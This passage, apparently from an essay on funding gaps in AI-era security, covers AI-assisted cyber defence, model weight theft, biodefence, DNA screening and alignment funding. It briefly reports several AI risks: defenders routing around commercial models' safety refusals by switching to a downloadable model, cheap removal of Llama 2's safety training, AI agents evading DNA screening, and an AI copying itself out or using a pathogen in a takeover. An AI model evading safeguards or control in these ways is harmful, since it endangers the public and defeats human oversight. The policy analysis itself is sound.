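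A more ambitious proposal, *The Great Refactor*, would use AI to translate critical open-source code into Rust, a programming language that prevents most memory errors. These errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't, make up most of the flaws from Anthropic's scans that have public records. The proposal was published in 2025 by the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, and would cost about $100 million. None of the company or government programmes in the table lists the project as a recipient. In July 2026, the European Commission announced a related prize, a "Grand Challenge" on repairing flaws with AI.

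### Small utilities and hospitals

A fix only protects a system once someone installs it. The breach at Hugging Face showed how much it matters to have staff who can respond to an attack. The company's own AI tools flagged the attack, and its staff then used AI to go through more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker in hours, which would normally take days.

Hugging Face's staff ran into one obstacle that money would not have removed. The commercial AI models they tried first refused to analyse the attack because the safety filters couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, and ran it on their own computers. OpenAI has since given Hugging Face access to models with fewer restrictions, and in October Anthropic expanded its programme for verified security professionals. The companies that had caused the problem fixed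 much of it within a few months, without grant funding.

A rural hospital can't respond like that. It may have no security staff to call in over a weekend and no computers able to run a large model. Organisations that run essential services have long been short of money, staff and time for security, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026). Credits for an AI product help a little with the shortage of money, but they help with the shortages of staff and time only if somebody has time to learn the product.

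AI companies can help such organisations when they supply people as well as software. After attacks on American water systems, OpenAI offered affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits, access and technical help. OpenAI says teams used the help to check code and settings, write patches and confirm that they worked, without interrupting the water supply.

OpenAI is now testing a more regular version with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which warns thousands of American public bodies about cyberattacks. It offers guided training and hands-on help, which is close to what small operators need, but the pilot covers only an initial group of water systems and other public bodies.

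Much of the other help has gone to larger organisations. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the partners it added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing such partners makes sense because a supplier's fix can reach all of its customers, although the customers still have to install it. OpenAI's second meeting for utilities drew participants who together serve more than half the US population, but a few very large companies could account for much of that share.

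CISA dropped some of its free security assessments about a week before OpenAI announced its $1 billion commitment. Nobody has shown that one decision caused the other, and OpenAI's commitment doesn't replace the assessments, since an AI model can't inspect a treatment plant in person. At $150,000 per person, $1 billion in cash would pay nearly 6,700 security engineers for a year, several times the number of staff CISA has lost.

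Premise 3 is therefore half true for small operators, because another funder did step in but did not offer what they lacked most. A donor who pays for security staff shared by twenty small water companies isn't duplicating OpenAI's offer of credits, and may make those credits more useful.

### Protecting AI models from theft

An AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who steals them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. Theft also makes alignment research less effective, because a thief can retrain even a well-aligned model. In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish of the nonprofit Palisade Research described how his group had removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars.

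Ladish used a scale of five security levels from the research organisation RAND. Level 2 stops ordinary criminals, level 3 stops well-resourced groups that don't work for a government, and level 5 stops the most capable states when they make a company a priority. He guessed that most AI companies were between levels 2 and 3. RAND suggested that the research needed for level 5 might take five years, and Ladish guessed that reaching it would cost about a third of an AI company's budget.

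Companies have a strong interest in protecting something so valuable, and Ladish expected this to take them to level 3 or perhaps level 4. He doubted that competition would let them go further. Even a government with strong reasons to keep a secret can fail, as when China obtained plans for the American F-35 fighter partly by breaking into less secure suppliers.

These estimates are nearly three years old, and security at the leading companies was already improving when Ladish made them. Anthropic had gone from two part-time security staff in 2022 to a few dozen people, and planned to double that number soon. But none of the responses in the table pays an AI company to raise its own security to level 5. The American order mentions protecting intellectual property from theft, and calls for security safeguards when developers share unreleased models with the government. It sets no standard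 for how developers themselves must store those models.

Ordinary grants are poorly suited to closing this gap. If Ladish's estimate is even roughly right, no foundation could pay for the protection itself, and one that tried would be subsidising very rich companies. He thought governments and AI companies should address the problem in partnership. Philanthropy could pay for research that every company would use, such as security standards and designs for hardware that is harder to tamper with. The same work could help protect against a takeover, since controls that stop a spy from copying a model's weights should also make it harder for the model to copy itself to outside computers.

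### Independent research on AI and hacking

Governments and donors also need to know how dangerous AI-assisted hacking is becoming, and most of the evidence comes from companies that sell AI. The Paris Peace Forum argues that the research governments need to anticipate what comes next is "nobody's budget line". The Forum and the French Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA consulted researchers and funders in ten countries, who described calls for proposals that cover either AI or cybersecurity, and reviewers who reject work that falls between the two.

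Public money has gone mainly to governments' own testing. Germany approved an AI security institute in June 2026, but it funds no outside research so far, and neither does Japan's institute. The American order set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. These efforts inform the governments that run them, but outsiders can check little of the work.

"Nobody" is an exaggeration, since the Forum's own survey includes several exceptions. Canada funds publishable AI security research through projects worth several million dollars each, Britain has one of the most developed sets of public grants for AI safety, and Hewlett's new programme covers part of the area. The Forum also has an interest in the claim, because it is inviting funders to join a coalition it leads.

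Its headline comparison is also weak. It says that for every $400 invested in making AI more capable, philanthropists give about $1 to AI safety and security research, and almost none of that dollar goes to research on hacking. But its own notes put philanthropic spending at around $200 million a year and investment in AI at hundreds of billions, a ratio of at least 1,000 to 1. Even an accurate ratio would not show how much research on hacking the world needs.

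The Forum's evidence on speed is more convincing. It cites an early 2026 estimate that the length of the hacking tasks AI models can complete on their own was doubling every 4.7 months. An American funder told the Forum that it needs, at best, about five months to go from inviting proposals to paying out money. In that time, models able to handle tasks twice as long could have overtaken the ones a researcher proposed to study.

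The Forum concludes that how money is allocated matters more than the total. This partly supports the objection, since a bigger budget routed through the same committees might achieve little. But it also means that the large sums already spent on AI and on cybersecurity don't imply that anyone is covering the area where the two overlap. A fund that could judge both subjects and pay within weeks would be unusual.

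Researchers also need access to the models, and developers can grant or withdraw it. A donor can pay for computing power and salaries but can't buy access to a model that a company won't share.

### How far 2026 supports the objection

The year's best support for premise 3 comes from funding for finding software flaws. A donor who had planned to fund AI scanning of major software in early 2026 would have brought that work forward by a few months at most, because Anthropic then offered $100 million in credits for the same thing. This counts against the assumption that only philanthropists will respond to a new AI threat.

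Timing matters more for the public programmes. Suppose a philanthropist had opened a vulnerability centre like Britain's on 7 April, 200 days before the government announced its own. If the centre's benefits were spread evenly over five years, those 200 days would account for 11% of them. With v = 10 and u = 1, the grant would be worth about 2.1. If half the danger fell in those 200 days, because attackers were gaining new tools faster than defenders could repair old software, the grant would be worth 6. The low figure for exploited flaws in early 2026 supports the smaller estimate, though attackers may have caught up since.

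For maintainers and small operators, p has so far been low for paid staff and high for AI tools, so premise 2 is wrong as a statement about the whole field. More money for scanning adds to a backlog of reports that maintainers already can't get through, whereas money for repairs reduces it. The objection is right about the work that AI companies sell, but those companies have little commercial reason to pay a volunteer in another country or a technician at a small waterworks.

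## Which defences against engineered pandemics still lack funding?

Reusable respirators and cleaner indoor air have the clearest funding gaps. Both should work against almost any airborne pathogen, but nobody has agreed to pay for either on a large scale. Governments spend far more on vaccines and drugs, and in 2026 AI companies offered computing power for developing them and for detecting outbreaks. Governments now have rules for screening DNA orders but provide little money for it.

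### Why biodefence budgets can miss the threat

Most public money for biodefence goes to vaccines, drugs and research for diseases on official lists. Only 0.3% of the main US budgets is set aside for an unknown disease. Planning from a list works reasonably well against natural outbreaks, but someone designing a weapon can choose a pathogen that isn't on the list.

Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who leads Coefficient Giving's biosecurity work, argues in *The four pillars* that no list of biological threats could be complete. Soviet weapons scientists tried to combine smallpox with Ebola and engineered a strain of plague that resisted more than 15 antibiotics. Most lists would also have left out mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of the molecules that all known life uses. Immune systems might not recognise them, so they could infect people, animals and plants.

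AI could give a small group the expertise that once required a state programme. An AI system attempting a takeover might also use a pathogen, since disease can't harm it. Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that good defences could make biological weapons less appealing to such a system, because an attack would achieve less.

Spending on defences against listed diseases still gives some protection, because an attacker with AI's help might prefer a virus that is known to kill. One researcher synthesised horsepox, a relative of smallpox, for about $100,000. The US has spent well over $1 billion on smallpox vaccine for its whole population. That vaccine would be very valuable if someone made smallpox, but nearly useless against an unrelated virus.

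Pathogen-agnostic defences work against any infectious agent. Most rely on something every pathogen has to do, such as enter the body. A filter that stops small particles works regardless of what they are.

### The Snyder-Beattie plan

Snyder-Beattie's plan has four parts: protective equipment, buildings that keep pathogens out, early detection and medical countermeasures. The first three are meant to keep society running until scientists can develop the fourth. He thinks they could be in place by the end of 2027, for less than $1 billion:

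- **Respirators** for 30 million critical workers in the US would cost less than $500 million.
- **Protected buildings** would need perhaps $5 million to $10 million a year, to work out how ordinary people could seal and clean a building in an emergency.
- **Detection** would need less than about $100 million a year.

Two years of the running costs would bring the total to about $720 million, which is consistent with the budget. But the $500 million covers respirators only for Americans, while Snyder-Beattie wants most of the world's critical workers to have one within 24 hours of an emergency. His interviewer at 80,000 Hours guessed that the world has a billion essential workers. Even at $10 each, their respirators would cost $10 billion.

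The budget also leaves out medical countermeasures, which Snyder-Beattie expects would eventually end a catastrophe. If they took several years to arrive, the other three defences would have to last much longer than he plans for.

Coefficient Giving was spending most of its biosecurity budget on prevention, including DNA screening, when Snyder-Beattie gave the interview. The table below includes DNA screening, although it is not one of his four pillars.

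| Defence | Cost of deployment | Who pays now | What lacks a payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reusable respirators | $300 million for 30 million US workers at a hoped-for $10 each; $1 billion to $2 billion for 50 million at $20 to $40 each | BARDA funded the development of one design | Buying, storing and delivering them |
| Cleaned indoor air | $5 million to $10 million a year for emergency methods; unknown for permanent equipment | Mostly philanthropic research grants | Safety studies, emergency supply plans and installation |
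| Sequencing for unknown pathogens | Under about $100 million a year for a first system; about $12 billion a year for a dense US network | US homeland security ($40 million for detection research), the OpenAI Foundation and the new British laboratory | Permanent operation |
| DNA screening | Unknown | DNA suppliers, plus nonprofits that provide free software | Government testing of screening software, and work on benchtop machines |
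| Rapid countermeasures | Tens of billions of dollars | BARDA ($1,050 million in 2026), other governments and vaccine organisations | Making and delivering doses worldwide at short notice |

### Reusable respirators

An elastomeric respirator is a tight-fitting rubber or silicone mask with replaceable filters. The type Snyder-Beattie favours lets through about 1% of airborne particles, which gives it a protection factor of 100. If it also filters exhaled air, transmission between two wearers falls by a factor of 100 × 100, or 10,000. Snyder-Beattie thinks that would stop even measles.

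The US stockpile held about 540 million disposable N95 masks in 2022, according to *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research group. At one mask a day, they would last the country's roughly 50 million essential workers less than 11 days. A six-month supply would be about 9 billion masks, which would cost $9 billion at $1 each. A reusable respirator lasts for thousands of shifts and costs $20 to $40 by FAS's estimate, so equipping the same workers would cost $1 billion to $2 billion.

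Snyder-Beattie is reasonably confident that manufacturers could cut the price of a respirator to $10 by using cheaper silicone, simplifying the design and producing far more. Studies he cites suggest that protecting 12 million to 45 million people would keep essential services running in the US. At $10 each, 30 million respirators would cost $300 million, plus storage and delivery.

A $300 million stockpile of respirators would only have to reduce the damage from a pandemic slightly to justify its cost. Snyder-Beattie says a respirator keeps for about 20 years. If pandemics as bad as COVID-19, which cost the United States about $16 trillion, come once a century, there is an 18% chance of at least one in that time. The stockpile would therefore pay for itself if it reduced the damage from such a pandemic by about 0.01%, or 0.03% if storage and delivery tripled the price.

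Nobody has made this purchase, though it looks like a good one. Hospitals can already buy reusable respirators, but Snyder-Beattie acknowledges that health workers dislike them because they look frightening and make it harder to talk. Condensation also builds up inside, and a beard can break the seal. These are good reasons for a hospital to prefer disposable masks for everyday use, but they don't justify a country going without a reserve. FAS also reports that many states have begun throwing out masks they bought in 2020 as the masks expire and the memory of the shortage fades.

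Another objection is that N95 masks were available during COVID-19 and didn't stop it. Snyder-Beattie replies that there were too few for essential workers, and that people would take more care with a disease that killed nearly everyone it infected. The second reply is plausible for the worst cases but weaker for a pandemic only a few times deadlier than COVID-19, when many people might still wear masks badly or not at all.

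Mirror bacteria would be harder to stop. They could spread through soil and dust, so a worker outdoors would have only the hundredfold reduction in exposure from their own respirator, without the added protection of a mask on an infected person. Snyder-Beattie thinks this might be enough, but isn't sure. Workers would also need somewhere clean to take the respirator off.

BARDA, the US agency that funds the development of medical defences, paid for research behind the EM Pro, the one-piece respirator that Snyder-Beattie showed in his interview. No comparable programme is buying it for essential workers, and he was setting up a nonprofit to explore whether philanthropists could. BlueDot's *Respirator Stockpile Advocacy* describes a role for someone to spend two or three years persuading a single government to commit to a large stockpile. If governments still need persuading, a donor who buys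 respirators is unlikely to displace a government purchase that is already under way.

But philanthropy could later displace government spending. Snyder-Beattie suggests that a philanthropist could cover all of Norway for $50 million. Norway could easily afford this itself, and would have less reason to pay once someone else had. If philanthropists instead paid to lower the price, or to run a campaign like the one BlueDot describes, governments would bear more of the cost.

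### Cleaned indoor air

Filters remove pathogens from the air, and ultraviolet light can kill them. The most promising kind is far-UVC, whose short wavelength damages microbes but barely penetrates human skin. Far-UVC lamps could run while people are in the room and wouldn't require major changes to a building.

Few buildings have such lamps, so Snyder-Beattie has also looked for methods that could work at short notice. One is triethylene glycol, a gas-processing chemical whose vapour kills microbes. The US makes enough to continuously treat all its industrial floor space and some of its homes. Studies in military barracks in the 1940s found that glycol vapours cut airborne pathogens by a factor of about 10,000. But fresh air carries the vapour away, and Snyder-Beattie expects only about a 30-fold reduction in practice.

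His target for an emergency shelter is much higher, between 1,000-fold and 100,000-fold. He wants a guidebook or AI assistant that would let a randomly chosen group of people reach it within two weeks, using materials they already have or can get from a stockpile. For example, they might make air filters from household insulation and push air through them with a furnace fan. He calls this idea speculative, and the $5 million to $10 million a year would pay for finding out whether it works.

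That makes it a good fit for philanthropy, because a donor could find out for a few million dollars whether a much larger investment is worthwhile. If the methods work, governments could prepare supplies in advance. More research is also needed on whether it is safe to breathe glycol vapour for months.

Snyder-Beattie gives no price for fitting permanent lamps or filters throughout a country, and the cost would depend heavily on how many buildings needed them. A landlord who installs them pays the whole bill, while most of the benefit goes to tenants, visitors and everyone those people would have infected. Building codes could require clean air as they require fire exits, but officials would first need good evidence that a given system prevents infections. Philanthropists already seem to pay for much of the research on far-UVC light, but until someone funds large trials, building owners have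 little reason to pay for installation.

### Sequencing for unknown pathogens

Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as wastewater or a patient's swab, whereas an ordinary laboratory test looks for one microbe. Software searches the results for anything new or suspicious. Sequencing matters most for a pathogen that spreads for months or years before making people seriously ill, as HIV does. An airborne virus with the same delay could infect most of the world before doctors noticed it.

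Snyder-Beattie wants any new pathogen identified at least a month before most people would have caught it. If infections double every three days, they grow about a thousandfold in a month (ten doublings), so a detection system would have to raise the alarm when about 0.1% of people, or roughly 8 million worldwide, had been infected. At that rate, an outbreak that began with one person would take nearly ten weeks to reach 8 million, which would leave time to collect and analyse many samples.

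His estimate of less than $100 million a year is far below the $122 billion over ten years that Shulman and Thornley allowed for a nationwide system in the US. His is for a sparse network, which can catch a pathogen that is already spreading around the world. A dense network like theirs could find it in a single city and might let officials contain it there. The cost of detection therefore depends on how early the warning has to come.

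AI might help an attacker disguise a pathogen from such a system. Snyder-Beattie expects defenders to have the advantage in the long run, because checking whether something is dangerous should be easier than creating it. That may be too optimistic, since an attacker needs only one dangerous sequence that defenders fail to recognise. But a sequence that keeps doubling from week to week is suspicious even if nobody knows what it does.

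More funders have taken an interest in detection than in respirators or clean air. The US homeland security department pays for detection research, the OpenAI Foundation supports SecureBio's early-warning system, and Britain has made detection one of two initial tasks for a new laboratory. A donor who funds another pilot therefore has a real chance of paying for work that one of them would have funded. But most of the money they have announced is for research and development, and a warning system is useful only if someone keeps paying to run it, even in years without an outbreak.

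### Screening DNA orders

Screening happens earlier, before anyone has made a pathogen. A supplier compares each order with a database of dangerous sequences and checks who the customer is. If something looks wrong, staff can ask questions, refuse the order or report it.

The main industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, has 36 member companies with about 80% of the world market, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*. Members follow a shared screening protocol, but membership is voluntary, and a determined attacker could try the companies outside the consortium, which have about 20% of the market.

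On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a new policy, 15 months after its own deadline. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security nonprofit, sets out the main requirements. By October 2027, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must:

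- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, using software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified
- verify its customers
- report flagged orders
- keep records for at least eight years.

The same rule applies to benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in a laboratory. They must not run any job that verified software hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years.

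The policy replaces a 2024 framework that also made screening a condition of federal research funding, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. That framework relied largely on suppliers to vouch for themselves, but NIST will test them under the new policy.

The new US rules on synthetic DNA do not cover private laboratories, companies and individuals without federal funding. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, relays three experts' reactions from a report in *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted whether NIST would get the money for so much work in so little time. Kevin Esvelt of MIT said an attacker could split an order into pieces too short to require screening. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy applies only to new benchtop machines, and that a pathogen can be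 modified without ordering its DNA. She also wants more spent on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

The rules may still have an effect abroad. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign suppliers could adopt screening to keep access to American customers. That would be easier than negotiating a treaty, but it gives suppliers without American customers no reason to change.

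Closing the largest gap mainly requires a law. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). NTI wants Congress to merge two existing bills into one that covers every supplier. Responsible suppliers have a commercial reason to support regulation, because they currently compete with firms that save money by skipping the checks.

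Technical progress may weaken screening even if Congress acts. Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that funds biosecurity work, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) warn in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that screening gene-length orders is no longer enough on its own, because scientists have become better at building genomes from short fragments. AI agents may also find ways around current screening software. Sentinel is funding responses to both problems, but is prepared to give screening a lower priority if those responses fail.

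Monrad and colleagues also say that securing benchtop machines is necessary for their 2030 goal and that, as far as they can tell, nobody works on it full-time. Paying one or two people to do so would take a tiny share of any biodefence budget, so of the five defences, this is the clearest example of a neglected task in a well-known field.

### Rapid vaccines and treatments

Rapid countermeasures are vaccines and drugs that scientists design after identifying a new pathogen. Unlike a respirator, each one has a specific target, but the method of making them can be pathogen-agnostic if a factory can switch from one vaccine to another by changing a few ingredients. mRNA vaccines, which lost some of their US funding in 2025, come close to this.

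This is the best funded of the five defences and also the most expensive. The $33.2 billion that US health agencies sought for BARDA is more than 30 times Snyder-Beattie's budget for his first three pillars. A $50 million donation to vaccine development would equal about 5% of BARDA's current annual budget. The same sum would pay for at least five years of Snyder-Beattie's work on protected buildings.

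Large budgets in rich countries don't guarantee that everyone else gets doses. Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poorer countries, has set up a First Response Fund for emergencies and used it to deploy mpox vaccines in Africa. In Gavi's *Preparing for AI-Enabled Bioweapons*, its chief executive argues that the world still lacks a predictable source of money for deploying countermeasures on the scale an engineered pandemic would require. Donor governments are cutting aid in favour of conventional defence. Gavi has an interest in asking for more money, but it is also the organisation that would have to find it during an outbreak. Development banks are better suited than foundations to provide the amounts needed.

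### What AI companies and Britain offered in 2026

In October 2026 the British government promised £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent nonprofit that will use AI to find new biological threats and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that the two companies will add up to £200 million, none of it in cash. OpenAI is giving £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in credits, model access and technical support. The announcement didn't include a director, site, start date or the number of years the public money has to last.

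OpenAI's share includes access to GPT-Rosalind through Rosalind Biodefense, a programme it launched earlier in the year. The company introduced the model in April for research in biology and medicine (OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026)). According to OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program*, the model is free for people working on disease surveillance, outbreak modelling, medical countermeasures and non-drug protections. The company limits advanced capabilities to vetted partners (OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*), a sensible precaution because the same knowledge could help an attacker.

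This help is most useful where analysis or design is the bottleneck. A model can search sequencing data for an unusual virus or suggest a vaccine candidate, but it can't deliver respirators to power-plant workers. Credits could help an engineer design a cheaper mask, yet most of a stockpile's cost comes from making and storing the masks. The British laboratory therefore reduces the need for donations for AI-assisted detection and vaccine design, but leaves the gaps in respirators and clean air almost as large as before.

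### Who paid for DNA screening

DNA screening has moved further from private initiative to government rule than most of these defences, so its history offers some evidence on whether philanthropy brings in public money. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces that history to 2002, when scientists in New York built a working poliovirus from synthetic DNA.

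Companies were the first to pay for screening DNA orders. Blue Heron Biotech was one of the earliest to do so, and after the 2001 anthrax attacks it agreed to test screening software from Craic Computing. In 2006 a *Guardian* reporter bought a short fragment of the smallpox genome and had it sent to a house in London, showing that checks were patchy. That summer, Blue Heron and six competitors formed a consortium, partly to prevent badly written laws. The consortium depended on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

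The US government contributed advice. In December 2006 a federal advisory board recommended common screening standards and proposed requiring federally funded researchers to use suppliers that met them. An interagency group preferred voluntary guidance, which was easier to update and didn't require the government to build a regulatory system. The health department published that guidance in 2010. By then, five companies had formed the consortium that still leads the industry.

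This meant suppliers had to pay for screening themselves. Experts had to review suspicious orders, and the cost of their time took up a growing share of revenue as the price of DNA fell. In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers proposed a cheaper, fully automated check, then withdrew it after critics said it was less effective than what many firms were already doing. Even so, a 2015 review found that most suppliers were following the voluntary guidance.

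Universities and nonprofits later covered part of the cost by building shared tools. The MIT Media Lab launched SecureDNA in 2019 to automate screening while keeping customers' orders secret. NTI and the World Economic Forum called for a common international system in 2020, and IBBIS, a new nonprofit, has since released free, open-source software. Coefficient Giving has funded both better screening methods and efforts to get screening into regulation. Tessa Alexanian, who helped build the IBBIS software and advised on several policies, now leads Sentinel's DNA programme.

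The government tied screening to research funding only in 2024, and the stronger version won't take full effect until October 2027, nearly 21 years after the government's own advisers proposed the idea. Philanthropy most likely contributed by making the rules easier to adopt, providing free software for small suppliers and people who knew how to write workable standards. It didn't invent the policy, and companies had wanted clear rules from the start. Nobody knows how much longer the government would have taken without philanthropy's help.

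There was very little public money here for philanthropy to replace. Philanthropy helped bring about a government policy that now requires thousands of laboratories to buy from suppliers that screen. But NIST's duties under the policy are "subject to the availability of funding", suppliers still pay for daily screening, and philanthropists still pay to keep the tools ahead of new techniques. If Congress doesn't fund NIST, donors may have to choose between paying for the government's tests themselves and leaving in place a rule that nobody can properly enforce.

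## Is alignment research still small and short of people rather than money?

Premise 4 of the objection, that alignment research is small, is still true compared with cybersecurity, which employs millions of people. But alignment research is much larger than most AI-specific hardening, and the main donors to AI safety are on course to give about three times as much in 2026 as in 2025. Premise 5, that the field is short of people, is true of experienced researchers, who are now harder to find than money. That makes extra donations to alignment research less useful, unless AI can do more of the research.

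### How many people do the work

The figure of 1,100 people that 80,000 Hours cites comes from a count in September 2025. About 600 of them did technical work and about 500 did other work, such as policy and advocacy, up from roughly 300 and 100 in 2022. The total is the sum of estimates of the relevant staff at every organisation known to work on AI safety, based mostly on the organisations' websites.

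The 600 include many people who don't do alignment research. About 120 work at organisations that mainly test AI models for dangerous abilities or secure them against attack, and others run training programmes. But the count leaves out university researchers who don't describe their work as AI safety, and many Chinese institutes. It also includes only 90 technical safety staff across Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, which is probably far too few.

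Marcus Abramovitch gave a rough update in the comments on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026), a post by Luke Muehlhauser, who leads a team of grantmakers at Coefficient Giving. Abramovitch projected Stephen McAleese's 2022 and 2025 counts forward and got about 1,400 people for May 2026. One of Coefficient's grantmakers replied that this was probably too low because the earlier counts had missed company staff and academics.

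MATS, the mentoring programme, paid for a fuller count of the field in spring 2026. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes*, by a contractor who worked on the count, leaves the totals for MATS to publish but explains why any total will be uncertain. One funder held senior positions at four organisations and so could be counted more than once. Some organisations work only partly on AI risk. Non-Trivial, which supports young researchers in several fields, spends perhaps 10% to 25% of its effort on it. Contractors are also hard to count, and the author, who is one, doesn't appear in the data.

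Errors like these might double or halve the total, but alignment research would still be small compared with the 5 million people working in cybersecurity. Comparing it with AI-specific hardening is more useful to a donor. Chaver guessed that one to five people were working on how an AI company would monitor and respond to its own rogue systems. Alignment research has roughly a hundred times as many. If a field's small size is a reason to fund it, that favours this kind of hardening over alignment.

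### How much donors give

The table shows what six of the main funders gave to AI safety in 2025 and what they are likely to give in 2026. Most of the figures are estimates based on the funders' public statements.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | What the figures include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Technical research, policy, information security and training |
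| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Mostly money from donors it advises; the 2026 figure doubles its total for the first half of the year |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | A guess at its spending on resilience, including biosecurity and cyber defence |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | Preventing misuse, the welfare of AI systems, and cooperation between them |
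| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Research and efforts to restrict AI |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Mainly academic research |

Together, the six funders gave about $535 million to AI safety in 2025 and would give about $1.75 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving put philanthropic spending on climate change at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023. If that figure hasn't changed, climate philanthropy is five to nine times as large as the six funders' total for 2026, down from the roughly 20 times that Coefficient estimated for 2024.

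If returns are logarithmic and these donors are the only source of money, an extra dollar in 2026 achieves about 30% of what it would have achieved in 2025. This is only a rough guide to alignment research, because the totals include a lot of other spending. Coefficient's 2025 figure includes a fund for global catastrophic risks in general, and some of the money in the table pays for hardening instead of alignment.

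Adding up a longer list of funders also risks counting the same dollar twice. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, makes grants from $12 million it received from Coefficient, according to its *Grantmaking* page. Coefficient and Longview both advise other donors, so a donor and an adviser may each report the same gift.

### What the OpenAI Foundation is funding

The OpenAI Foundation owns about 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth roughly $130 billion in October 2026 (Olson, 2026, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*). In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, its chair, Bret Taylor, said the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year. That sum has to cover medical research, jobs and community programmes as well as resilience to AI.

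Within a few months of starting, the resilience programme was finalising more than $130 million in grants, according to the OpenAI Foundation. It has four areas:

- preventing, detecting and defending against engineered pandemics, with priority for pathogen-agnostic methods
- protecting essential systems whose owners can't afford to keep up with AI-assisted attackers
- making AI models safer, through independent testing, ways to verify that companies deploy their models safely, and alignment research
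- studying how AI affects young people.

The foundation's money therefore makes premise 3, that other funders would pay anyway, more plausible for both hardening and alignment. Its announcement mentions protective equipment and indoor air cleaning, which have the clearest funding gaps in pandemic defence. But the announcement didn't break down the $130 million, so it's unclear whether the foundation will buy respirators in bulk or only pay for research on them. A donor considering a respirator stockpile should ask the foundation first.

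The OpenAI Foundation's plans have also changed quickly. In the spring, Taylor listed only three resilience areas and left out cyber defence. The foundation later added it because, it said, large companies can pay to secure themselves but many other important organisations can't. It also said that OpenAI's early team had expected AI's benefits to depend mainly on solving alignment, but that it now sees alignment as only one part of the problem.

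### Pledges that depend on AI share prices

A much larger sum may follow from Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November 2026. The company sold shares at $83 each. They closed at $87.64 on 23 November (Canelakes, *'Voluntary, revocable'*, 2026), and by 4 December they were about 45% above the offer price, at roughly $120 (Fortune, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*, 2026). The table shows the value of three sets of pledges at $83 and at $120 a share.

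| Pledge | At $83 a share | At $120 a share | When the money could move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund (5% of the company) | $70 billion | $102 billion | No timetable yet |
| Shares pledged by employees, plus the company's matching gifts | $66 billion | $96 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| 80% of the seven founders' shares | $112 billion | $162 billion | Some from spring 2027, the rest by November 2027 |

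The value of the Public Benefit Fund alone rose by about $27 billion in the eleven days to 4 December, more than 15 times what the six funders above expect to give to AI safety in 2026. It could have fallen just as quickly.

None of the three pledges reserves money for alignment or hardening. Olson reports that Anthropic has suggested its fund could address AI's effects on jobs, and that the company says its safety research will continue in-house. Charities that work on extreme poverty and animal welfare also hope to benefit, according to Pollard (2026) in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The founders' pledges are the least certain, because the company's share prospectus describes them as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Employees can put shares into donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts with no deadline for paying the money out.

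Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, expects AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). If 1% of that went to AI safety, the field would receive $400 million a year, as much as Coefficient gave in 2025.

Stan warns that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' share prices. For example, Redwood Research, one of the groups OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient, whose main donors were early investors in Anthropic. A nonprofit that gets 60% of its income from AI shareholders who give in proportion to their wealth will lose 30% of its income if the shares halve in value.

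A fall in the shares would do less harm if it happened because AI turned out to be less capable than investors hoped, since the danger would be smaller too. If the cause were higher interest rates or a price war that cut profits, there would be less money to address the same danger. The worst case is a serious accident that frightens investors just as safety work becomes most urgent. Donors could protect their grantees by selling some shares early and investing the proceeds elsewhere, but most of Anthropic's employees and founders can't sell much before spring.

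The risk of losing these donors applies to alignment research and to any hardening they also support. Government budgets for cyber defence and pandemics are less exposed, so the loss would hurt most in areas that governments don't cover.

### What AI companies spend on alignment

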